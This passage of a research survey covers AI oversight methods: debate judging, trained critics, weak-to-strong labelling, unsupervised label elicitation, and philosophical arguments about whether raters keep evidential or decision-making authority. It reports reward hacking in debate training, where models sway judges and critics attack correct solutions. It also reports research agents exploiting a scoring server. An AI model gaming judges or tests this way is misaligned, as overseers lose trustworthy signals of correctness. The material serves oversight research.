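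Judges' confidence was informative in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. But in Wen and colleagues' reading task, training a model on approval led raters to make more mistakes with full confidence. Carro and colleagues' debaters had not been trained to win over the judges, and the judges' confidence might be less informative after such training.

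Weaker models gained little from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. When the researchers instructed models to start with true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three large models.

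In panels made up of copies of one model, copies in the minority also switched away from correct answers during discussion more often than from wrong ones (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels that mixed different models, those in the minority switched away from wrong answers more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. As with human experts, adding a different kind of judge may help more than adding another copy of the same one.

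Hearing from an opponent does not fully protect people from persuasive presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding professional-sounding jargon. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

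The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four kinds of manipulation had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so a typical piece of jargon probably has less effect. A model trained against human judges might find more effective kinds of manipulation.

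Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but that debater spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some or all of the difference may come from the stories. Based on these two figures, the judges did little better than chance overall. The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one earlier readers had most often blamed.

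People who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. This comparison does not show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate, but a developer could easily test this.

### Training a model against its critic

The experiments so far tested debate on models that had already finished training. It is more important to test whether a judge aided by debate stays accurate while a model is learning from the judge's verdicts, because training then selects for errors that judges miss.

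*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. The judge was a smaller model, and the researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

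In the ordinary version, a model wrote solutions and was rewarded for the judge's approval. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which the judge read before voting. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favored it, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic's reward rose as the judge's approval fell.

Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to solving the problem. The judge's verdicts became less and less informative about correctness. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not collapse.

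Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. Avoiding the collapse may matter more than this gain, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

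The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing very long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues penalized those over a set limit of at most 150 words. They think "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Critics also learned to attack correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them, because the reward favored attacking. A judge therefore cannot simply accept a trained critic's testimony, whereas Elasky and colleagues' judges could have done so with little loss. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often swayed it with false objections, and letting the solution's author reply in a further round kept the judge more accurate. That may be why rebuttals helped here but not in Elasky and colleagues'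 experiment, where critics had no stake in the verdict.

In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward the critic when it led the judge to the correct verdict. Training progressed slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. A critic may be able to detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

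All of these results come from mathematics with a model as judge. The experiment did not include choices between two research proposals or two explanations of a treatment, where a critic may not be able to show that any single line is wrong.

### Questions that do not come apart

Debate works best when a large question contains a small one that settles it. The same is true of factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In the prime number example, every false total contains a false part, and the last part is easy to test.

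Many questions can't be fully broken down into subquestions whose answers a judge can look up. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses using AI agents to judge whether a more advanced AI system is safe. One subquestion might be how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately altered test model apply to the real system. Experts could agree on what happened in the experiment but disagree on its relevance. If a debate ends at this subquestion, the judge has to weigh the arguments without an established answer to check them against.

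Splitting the question can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this happens. Researchers could test it by giving experts the parts and the whole separately and checking whether they agree more on the parts. If they don't, the debate has only moved the disagreement from the whole question to its parts.

The judge also has to combine the answers to the parts, and those answers can share errors just as raters do. If ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident overall. A critic would have to argue about how the papers depend on one another, because no single paper contains the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no good way of handling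 this.

Debate cannot settle whether a patient should accept a treatment's side effects. A judge could check the debating models' figures for nausea and survival, but neither model can show that the patient is wrong about how much nausea to accept for a better chance of survival.

Debate can make ratings less useful when the aim is to learn how people react. A rater who has read two arguments about whether a phrase is offensive no longer responds to it as an ordinary reader would, so their considered opinion is poorer evidence of how their community would react. That opinion may still be valuable for other purposes.

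### What a judge must still do reliably

For questions that do break into checkable parts, we can calculate how reliable the judge needs to be. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. A person runs a series of checks on a fixed claim, rejects it if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed.

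Let d be the chance that a check exposes a false claim if the person carries it out properly, and let c be the chance that the person does so. Both are minimums that must hold whatever the model says. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − cd. If d and c are the same for every check, it passes n checks with probability at most

(1 − cd)ⁿ.

If the claim is true and the model always supplies the information needed for each check, the claim passes all n checks with probability at least cⁿ. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

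Suppose each check would expose a false claim half the time, and the person carries out 99% of checks correctly. After five checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 0.505⁵, or about 3%, and the chance of accepting a true one is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the person carried out only 90% of checks correctly, they would need six checks to guarantee a less than 5% chance of accepting a false claim, and the chance of accepting a true one could be as low as about 53%.

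Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that claims its conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that a particular speaker cannot be in two sessions at once, and checks a few against the original records. The organizer picks these at random so that the model cannot steer the checks away from a requirement that fails. If only one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of testing it. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule would have to pass 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. But the guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes all 332 is practically zero.

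Splitting a review into smaller checks is worthwhile only if the checks are powerful enough and much easier than one full review. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

This kind of guarantee requires the person to be reliable at every stage of the exchange, not just on average, even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Someone also has to justify the values of c and d. For the schedule, d follows from the number of requirements, but nobody has yet measured c for people in such reviews. The theory excludes preferences and contested judgments because they have no agreed truth to check against.

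The value of d is also unknown for an ordinary critique of a drug dose. A rater might confirm that every source in an answer exists and still miss that the answer confuses two drugs with similar names. The rater couldn't calculate how much the successful checks should reassure them.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for models that question each other without prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and then accepted or rejected them. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of correct initial answers and 14.9% of wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet kept its answer throughout. Haiku was therefore about 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

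On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the same judge accepted 25.0% of correct answers and 32.1% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that accepted answers were more likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

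## Taking labels from the model instead of the rater

If a judge cannot check an answer even with a critic's help, a developer could take labels from the model instead of from people. A model that has learned the right dose of a drug might produce better training labels than a rater. But it has also learned common mistakes about doses from its training text, so the developer needs a way to make it label answers by whether they are correct.

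### Learning more than the labels contain

One approach keeps the rater's imperfect labels and relies on the model to see past their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the rater's place. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To see how well the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

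PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

Strong models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level.

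The simplest explanation is that scattered errors average out, as they do when a reward model learns from many raters. A model that already has the concept of a correct dose can also use it to fit most of the supervisor's labels, but would have to memorize exceptions to fit the scattered mistakes.

The two models may also have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether this complementary knowledge explains how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with only 70%.

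Burns and colleagues got better results by also rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Results were much worse on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. One possibility is that a model learns more about science or grammar from its training text than about what a particular company's raters were told to prefer.

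### When the model learns the mistakes

A strong model can also learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. On the reward modeling task, when the supervisor was much weaker, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

Whether this happens depends on how easy the mistakes are to predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues gave the student labels with random errors, and it became much more accurate than the labels. When they used equally accurate labels whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, it gained little. In another test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student only had to copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the reward for confidence.

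In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students. This is encouraging, but those students had no special experience predicting small models. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be much better at predicting human mistakes, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. If raters rely on an outdated reference book, the training text probably contains the book's doses, repeated by many people. A model may therefore most easily copy the shared misconceptions that make raters poor evidence.

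### Labels without a rater

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the rater's labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. Like peer prediction among models, it uses no ground truth. It gives a labeled dataset D the score

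U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Suppose D contains four claims about doses. If the model gives each label a 90% probability after seeing the other three, P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the model can't predict the labels from one another and gives each 50%, P(D) is −2.77, so the search favors the first set. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, and the rule against contradictions is meant to prevent this. Without the rule, the method almost always gave every example the same label when comparing chatbot answers.

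Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations of the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
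4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

ICM repeats the last three steps, and the developer then trains the model on the resulting labels. With the paper's settings, ICM has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5 in the first round and a 2% chance in the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

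The separate step for fixing contradictions is necessary because the score barely penalizes them. With α at 50, raising one label's probability from 90% to 94% adds about 2.2 to U, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2.

On two tests, ICM nearly matched training on correct answers. It scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school math problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA.

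### Facts about authors and a taste in poems

To test ICM where models clearly outperform people, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man was more likely to have written. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers were known. Five human annotators answered correctly about 60% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. A model trained on ICM's labels answered correctly about 80% of the time, as did a model trained on the correct answers.

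They then designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference. ICM did no better than random guessing.

A blogger's gender leaves traces in their writing, and the model had learned to recognize them. But the preference for poems about the sun was not in the model or the instructions, and labels that favored vivid or well-rhymed poems would have been just as coherent. Anyone who said "I like poems about the sun" would have supplied the missing information, even if they knew far less about poetry than the model.

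A model might supply the right dose of a drug without help, but not one patient's view of how much nausea is worth enduring. It could guess what most patients would choose, but it would need to ask this patient to learn what they want, whether or not the patient should have the final say.

Widely shared preferences are a less clear case, because a model can learn about them from text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, taking the majority view of four people as correct. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from one person per comparison. The model's labels were therefore a slightly better guide to the majority view than individual raters' labels, but showing this required judgments from several people.

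They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. Another reward model assigned the scores, so they are only indirect evidence of what users would prefer. People had also told the model to look for the output that was "more helpful, harmless, and honest".

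A developer can also combine a limited number of human labels with labels from a model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on 30% of a set of human comparisons and had it label the rest. If the small model gave its preferred answer a probability p, that comparison got a weight of 2p − 1 in training the larger model. The larger model did better than one trained on all of the human labels, though here too the outputs were scored by a reward model.

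The weighting has a drawback when people really disagree. If p matches how people divide, a comparison that splits them 60 to 40 gets a weight of 0.2, and one that splits them 90 to 10 gets 0.8. The most divided cases then have the least influence on training, though a developer may especially want to learn about them.

### Weak labels on unfamiliar questions

Burns and colleagues trained and tested their models on questions of the same kind. Raters who know less than the model often have to judge unfamiliar material, where training on weak labels can do harm. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary pictures and had it label corrupted ones. The strong model trained on these labels did worse than its weak supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

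RAVEN combines labels from several weak supervisors. It first trains the strong model on examples that all the supervisors label alike, then continues training while adjusting how much weight each supervisor gets. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, even though RAVEN had no access to correct labels. But if the supervisors were pharmacists who all relied on the same outdated reference book, their shared mistakes would be among the first examples the model learned from.

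Preference labels can also transfer poorly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other datasets in the same category. One strong model beat its weak teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on but by only 0.52 on another. Limiting how far training could change the model's internal activity often helped, but one model trained this way was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on a second helpfulness dataset.

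The people who labeled the datasets had different instructions and may have wanted different things, so a model that learned one group's preferences correctly would still disagree with another group's. Some of this disagreement may therefore not be a failure to learn.

### Using weak labels only where the model is unsure

A developer could use the model's own labels where the model seems to know the answer and the rater's labels elsewhere. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model can answer a question correctly. The strong model learned from its own label when that estimate was above 80%, and otherwise from the weak supervisor's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

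The table shows accuracy with GPT-2 as the weak supervisor and a model with 14 billion parameters as the student.

| Test | Weak supervisor | Student, weak labels throughout | Student, selective labels | Student, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

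Selective labels helped on all three tests, but the classifier had to learn from questions with known answers, in this case science questions, and then pick out what the model knew in other subjects. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time on SciQ but only 48% on school math, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on math questions raised that to 69%.

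The examples in the paper also suggest that the classifier may partly be detecting odd answers, though six examples are weak evidence. The three questions with high scores come with correct proposed answers, such as "blood type", and the three with low scores come with wrong ones, such as "acid snow".

Selective labeling also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If the model has learned an outdated drug dose and assigns it high confidence, a pharmacist's correction never reaches the training data.

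### Consistent labels that are false

Suppose ICM labels every dose according to the outdated book. The labels need not contradict each other, and if the model has learned the book well, it can easily predict each label from the others. The score U could then be as high as it would be for the correct doses.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a similar point about an earlier method, contrast-consistent search. That method looks in a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives confident and opposite values to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. They showed that arbitrary features can meet this requirement. For example, a rule that assigns "yes" to questions with an odd number of words and "no" to all others would be perfectly confident and consistent.

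ICM requires labels to be mutually predictable, so it is unlikely to select such a strange rule, which a model would have difficulty inferring from the labels. It could still select a popular misconception, which a model may recognize at once. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It treats ICM and several other methods, including debate, as ways of making a model's behavior more coherent, and shows that increasing coherence works when what the model has already learned closely approximates the process that generated the data.

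*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. It used a method that needs less compute in place of ICM, along with several methods that read a model's internal activity. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

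The methods also failed to separate questions of fact from questions of value. When tested on a mix of math solutions and claims about what politics ought to be like, they were about as confident in the political claims as in the math solutions. A developer who relied on this confidence could train a model to treat one side of a political disagreement as factually correct.

### What people still have to check

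A developer can detect some failures without knowing the correct labels. If adding a stranger's opinion to the question changes the label, the model is not labeling by truth alone. But labels based on an outdated book would pass this test even when the book is wrong, because the stranger's opinion doesn't change what is in the book.

A developer can discover a model's misconception, like a rater's, only by including seed questions that test it, such as questions about drugs whose recommended dose has recently changed. The developer must either anticipate the misconception or choose questions varied enough to expose it by chance.

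People can also check a random sample of the model's labels. If 5% of the labels are false, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. So if careful checking finds no errors in 60 labels, the true error rate is probably below 5%. If the checkers overlook 30% of false labels, they need to check 85 for the same confidence. If they share the model's misconception, no sample is large enough to reveal it. As with seed questions, the result may not carry over to questions that nobody can settle.

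Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest that, for preferences, people write the principles an assistant should follow and use ICM to label which answers follow them. They think people would still need to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

Even the most successful recent work on weak labels relied on correct labels for scoring. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. On a set of chat preferences, two researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels.

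Some of the agents' ideas exploited the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one agent that noticed the most common answer to a math problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. People found such entries and disqualified them. One of the agents' best methods also brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. They learned this by testing the method against labels they already had, which would not exist for questions that nobody can answer.

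## Whether raters keep a role as evidence or as authority

If a model can supply better labels than people can, raters have nothing left to contribute on some questions of fact. But the model's better labels don't make raters unnecessary for questions about what people want and who may decide.

### The argument from incompetence

The argument has three premises:

1. Ratings give designers a reason to change a model only by being evidence.
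2. A rating is evidence only if designers know how reliable the rater is.
3. A capability gap takes that knowledge away.

If all three are true, ratings give designers no reason to change a model that knows more than the raters.

Ratings of a drug dose matter only as evidence, since they can't change whether the dose is safe. The same is true when designers ask whether a community finds a phrase offensive, because that is a fact about the community. But a patient's choice of treatment has authority. If the patient decides that a better chance of survival isn't worth the nausea, the doctor has a reason to stop the treatment, even if the doctor thinks the patient is making a mistake.

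The premise about known reliability is too strong, since designers need only some reason to think raters are more likely to approve right answers than wrong ones. For doses, that reason has to come from a test or an argument about the raters' skills, but for the phrase it can come from sampling, which requires no skill from raters beyond reporting their own reactions honestly. If 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen members of a community take offense, the share in the whole community is probably between 57% and 63%.

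Designers can still know how reliable raters are when the model knows more than the raters do. Establishing that gap requires comparing both the model's answers and the raters' verdicts with correct answers. Designers can use the same comparison to check, for example, whether doctors' approval of a dose is still good evidence that the dose is right, even if the doctors miss some errors.

The developer may also believe that the model knows more than the doctors about harder questions that nobody has settled, because it has improved on every kind of question that people can check. But neither the model nor the doctors have been measured on these harder questions. Relying on the model there means extrapolating from its record on easier questions, and the developer could extrapolate from the doctors' record in the same way.

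The two records may support different conclusions, though. Suppose that from the easiest to the hardest checkable questions, the model's accuracy falls only from 96% to 92%, while the share of wrong answers that doctors approve rises from 20% to 70%. On questions too hard to check, the developer then has some reason to trust the model and almost none to trust the doctors' approval, so the argument from incompetence succeeds in cases like this.

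It doesn't work for the phrase. A model that predicts survey results very accurately could replace most further surveys, but the developer would still need to run one occasionally to check the model, because people's reactions to words change.

### Choosing a role when designers know less too

Coyne suggests choosing the raters' role by the kind of standard a question has. If the standard doesn't depend on what anyone believes, as with whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, raters should supply evidence about the fact. If the standard consists of what a community believes or values, raters should supply evidence about that. When reasonable people persistently disagree and neither a fact nor a social convention settles the matter, ratings have nothing to be evidence of, which leaves only the extension role and the authority role.

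Coyne chooses between extension and authority partly on moral grounds. A company has property rights in its model and a reputation to protect, which favors extension for matters such as tone. Extension also keeps the company clearly responsible for what its model does. But it leaves decisions to a few people whom nobody chose, so Coyne favors authority for decisions with a large public impact.

The table shows his recommendations for four examples. The last column adds what changes if the model knows more than both the raters and the designers.

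| Task | Example | Coyne's recommendation | With a capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about what customers like | Little changes, since the designers may still choose |
| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Raters can decide whether the model answers, but not who won |
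| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about preferences | The model may predict surveys well, but surveys still have to check it |
| Factual accuracy | Is the model right about a medication dosage? | Evidence about facts | Raters need a tested ability to recognize wrong answers |

Coyne recommends treating raters' judgments about dosages as evidence because designers are no better than raters at judging them. This argument leaves out the model. It is a good reason for designers not to overrule raters with their own guesses, but it doesn't show that the ratings would improve a model that already judges dosages better than either group.

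Designers can't avoid the problem by giving raters the extension role. Suppose the designers rely on an outdated reference book that is wrong about 30% of doses. A pharmacist who is always right would agree with the designers 70% of the time and miss a cutoff of 75%, about the level OpenAI used to screen contractors for InstructGPT. A rater who relies on the same book would agree with them every time and pass, so the screening would select for the designers' mistakes.

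If the designers instead tell raters to get the dose right, whatever the designers believe, they are asking for evidence, and that evidence is no better than the raters' ability to recognize a correct dose. Designers can still ask raters to extend decisions they are competent to make, such as whether the model should name its source or when to send a user to a pharmacist.

### Why knowing best does not settle who decides

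The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A company would commit this fallacy if it proposed that a model's judgment should decide because the model knows more than everyone else.

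Estlund developed the point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that even if he and Caplan were sure that economists knew best, other reasonable citizens could doubt it, and expecting those citizens to accept the economists' authority would then be unjustified. Estlund does think that some people can legitimately give orders, but in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he writes that "because I know best" isn't a satisfactory justification.

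Estlund would let expertise justify authority if the claim to expertise were generally acceptable, leaving aside people with crazy views. Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming the case for democracy. This objection has some force, because someone has to decide whose doubts are reasonable. But the test distinguishes two of the running examples. Few people object when pharmacists set doses, while many would object if pharmacists decided how much nausea a patient should accept.

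In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) offers a different reason not to give the competent more power. People disagree about what justice requires and what counts as political competence, and their limited experience biases them toward their own interests. Anyone given less power under a disputed standard would have good reason to think that their interests counted for less. Democratic decisions let people see that others treat them as equals even when they lose a vote. Christiano also argues that a majority loses its authority when it violates people's liberal or democratic rights or denies them a basic economic minimum.

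The philosopher Jason Brennan replies to Estlund in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He notes that the fallacy Estlund describes is to treat expertise as sufficient for power over others. Brennan's own argument rests only on the claim that incompetent people should not have such power. If he is right, raters could lose their authority without the model gaining any.

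Brennan's claim applies to a patient panel that decides how a model should advise other people, but not to patients who choose their own treatment, because they aren't exercising power over anyone else. It would be wrong to let panel members vote on nausea while they believed it was fatal. But the developer could correct this mistake before the vote, and should try that before taking the vote away.

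### Aims, means and informed consent

Christiano also proposes a division of labor, which Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*. Citizens choose society's basic aims and the tradeoffs between them, and experts work out the means. Citizens have jobs and no time to master economics or law, but they can come to understand their own values and interests well. Experts can also reject an aim that conflicts with scientific findings. Citizens then help judge whether the resulting policies served the aims they chose.

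A developer can apply this division by asking patients what tradeoff they would accept instead of asking for a verdict on the treatment. Suppose a treatment causes severe nausea, and a model estimates that it raises the chance of surviving five years by 8 percentage points. A panel of five patients gives 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 points as the smallest gains that would make the nausea worthwhile for them. Four of them would therefore accept the treatment at the estimated gain.

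If a trial then shows that the real gain is 4 points, only two patients would accept the treatment. The developer can work this out without another vote because the patients' tradeoffs haven't changed. If the developer had recorded only four votes for the treatment and one against, the data would have mixed the patients' values with the model's mistake about survival.

This partly answers the objection that people's aims depend on facts they don't know. People can also be wrong about what their own values require. Ivanković discusses an example from Emma Bullock in which a Muslim patient refuses an intravenous drip to avoid breaking a fast, although his religion permits the drip. He replies that this kind of mistake arises only when people explicitly tie their values to an outside authority. That seems too narrow, because people who have never had weeks of severe nausea may also misjudge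 how much they would mind it. A panel should therefore include some people who have had it.

Christiano's proposal also depends on people being able to partly follow the experts' reasons. He describes a chain in which economists explain their work to policy analysts, who explain it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to citizens. Each group understands enough of the previous group's work to question it. When only a model can work out the effects of a treatment, nobody can question the model's work. Patients can still choose the tradeoff, but they can't tell whether the advice fits their choice.

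Medicine has long dealt with a similar gap in knowledge. Doctors usually know much more about a treatment than their patients do, but they need informed consent before giving it. The doctor has to explain the risks and alternatives. A patient who understands them and is capable of deciding may refuse, even if the doctor considers the refusal foolish.

The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) shows what this requires of the better-informed party. A doctor did not tell a pregnant woman with diabetes about the 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The doctor thought that serious harm was unlikely and that most women told of the risk would choose a caesarean, which the doctor believed was not in their interest. Complications during the birth left the baby with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take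 reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

The doctor was an expert on the size of the risk, but not on how much the woman should mind it. A model that withheld a side effect because patients might overreact would make the same mistake. However, informed consent does not give patients authority over which dose is safe, and it covers only their own treatment. A panel that makes decisions for other people needs some further basis for its authority.

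### Authority as a service

Another account of authority seems to favor whoever knows more. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. On this service conception, a pharmacist normally has authority over a patient's dose if the patient would do better by following the pharmacist's instructions than by working out the dose alone. The instruction then replaces the patient's own judgment. If the patient guesses 20 milligrams and the pharmacist says 10, the patient should take 10 rather than compromise on 15.

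A model that knew more about doses than the pharmacist could have the same kind of authority over both of them. It might even have authority over the choice of treatment, if it were better than patients at working out what their values require. But Raz later added the condition that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a dose clearly meets this condition, but choosing between longer life and less nausea may not. That choice may be more like choosing whom to marry, which few people would want to leave to even a very accurate system.

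Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* points out that an expert's instructions must also help people enough to justify the expert's authority, and they do not if people find it just as hard to identify what the instructions require as to weigh the reasons themselves. Citizens may also have reason to follow different experts, so that no single expert has authority over all of them. A model could likewise have authority over some users' doses but not over the doses of users who cannot tell whether it is reliable.

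On Raz's account, a patient panel could also have authority over designers, if the designers would treat patients better by following the panel than their own judgment. The panel would lose this authority once a model's predictions served patients even better. Christiano's argument from equality is a more lasting source of support for the panel, because it doesn't require the panel to make the best choices.

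### How a novice can choose whom to believe

People who can't judge an answer need some other way to tell who is likely to be right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. Designers are in this position when a doctor and a model recommend different doses and they don't know the right one. Goldman lists five things a novice can examine:

- the arguments that each expert gives
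- whether other experts agree
- how other experts assess the two, including through formal qualifications
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

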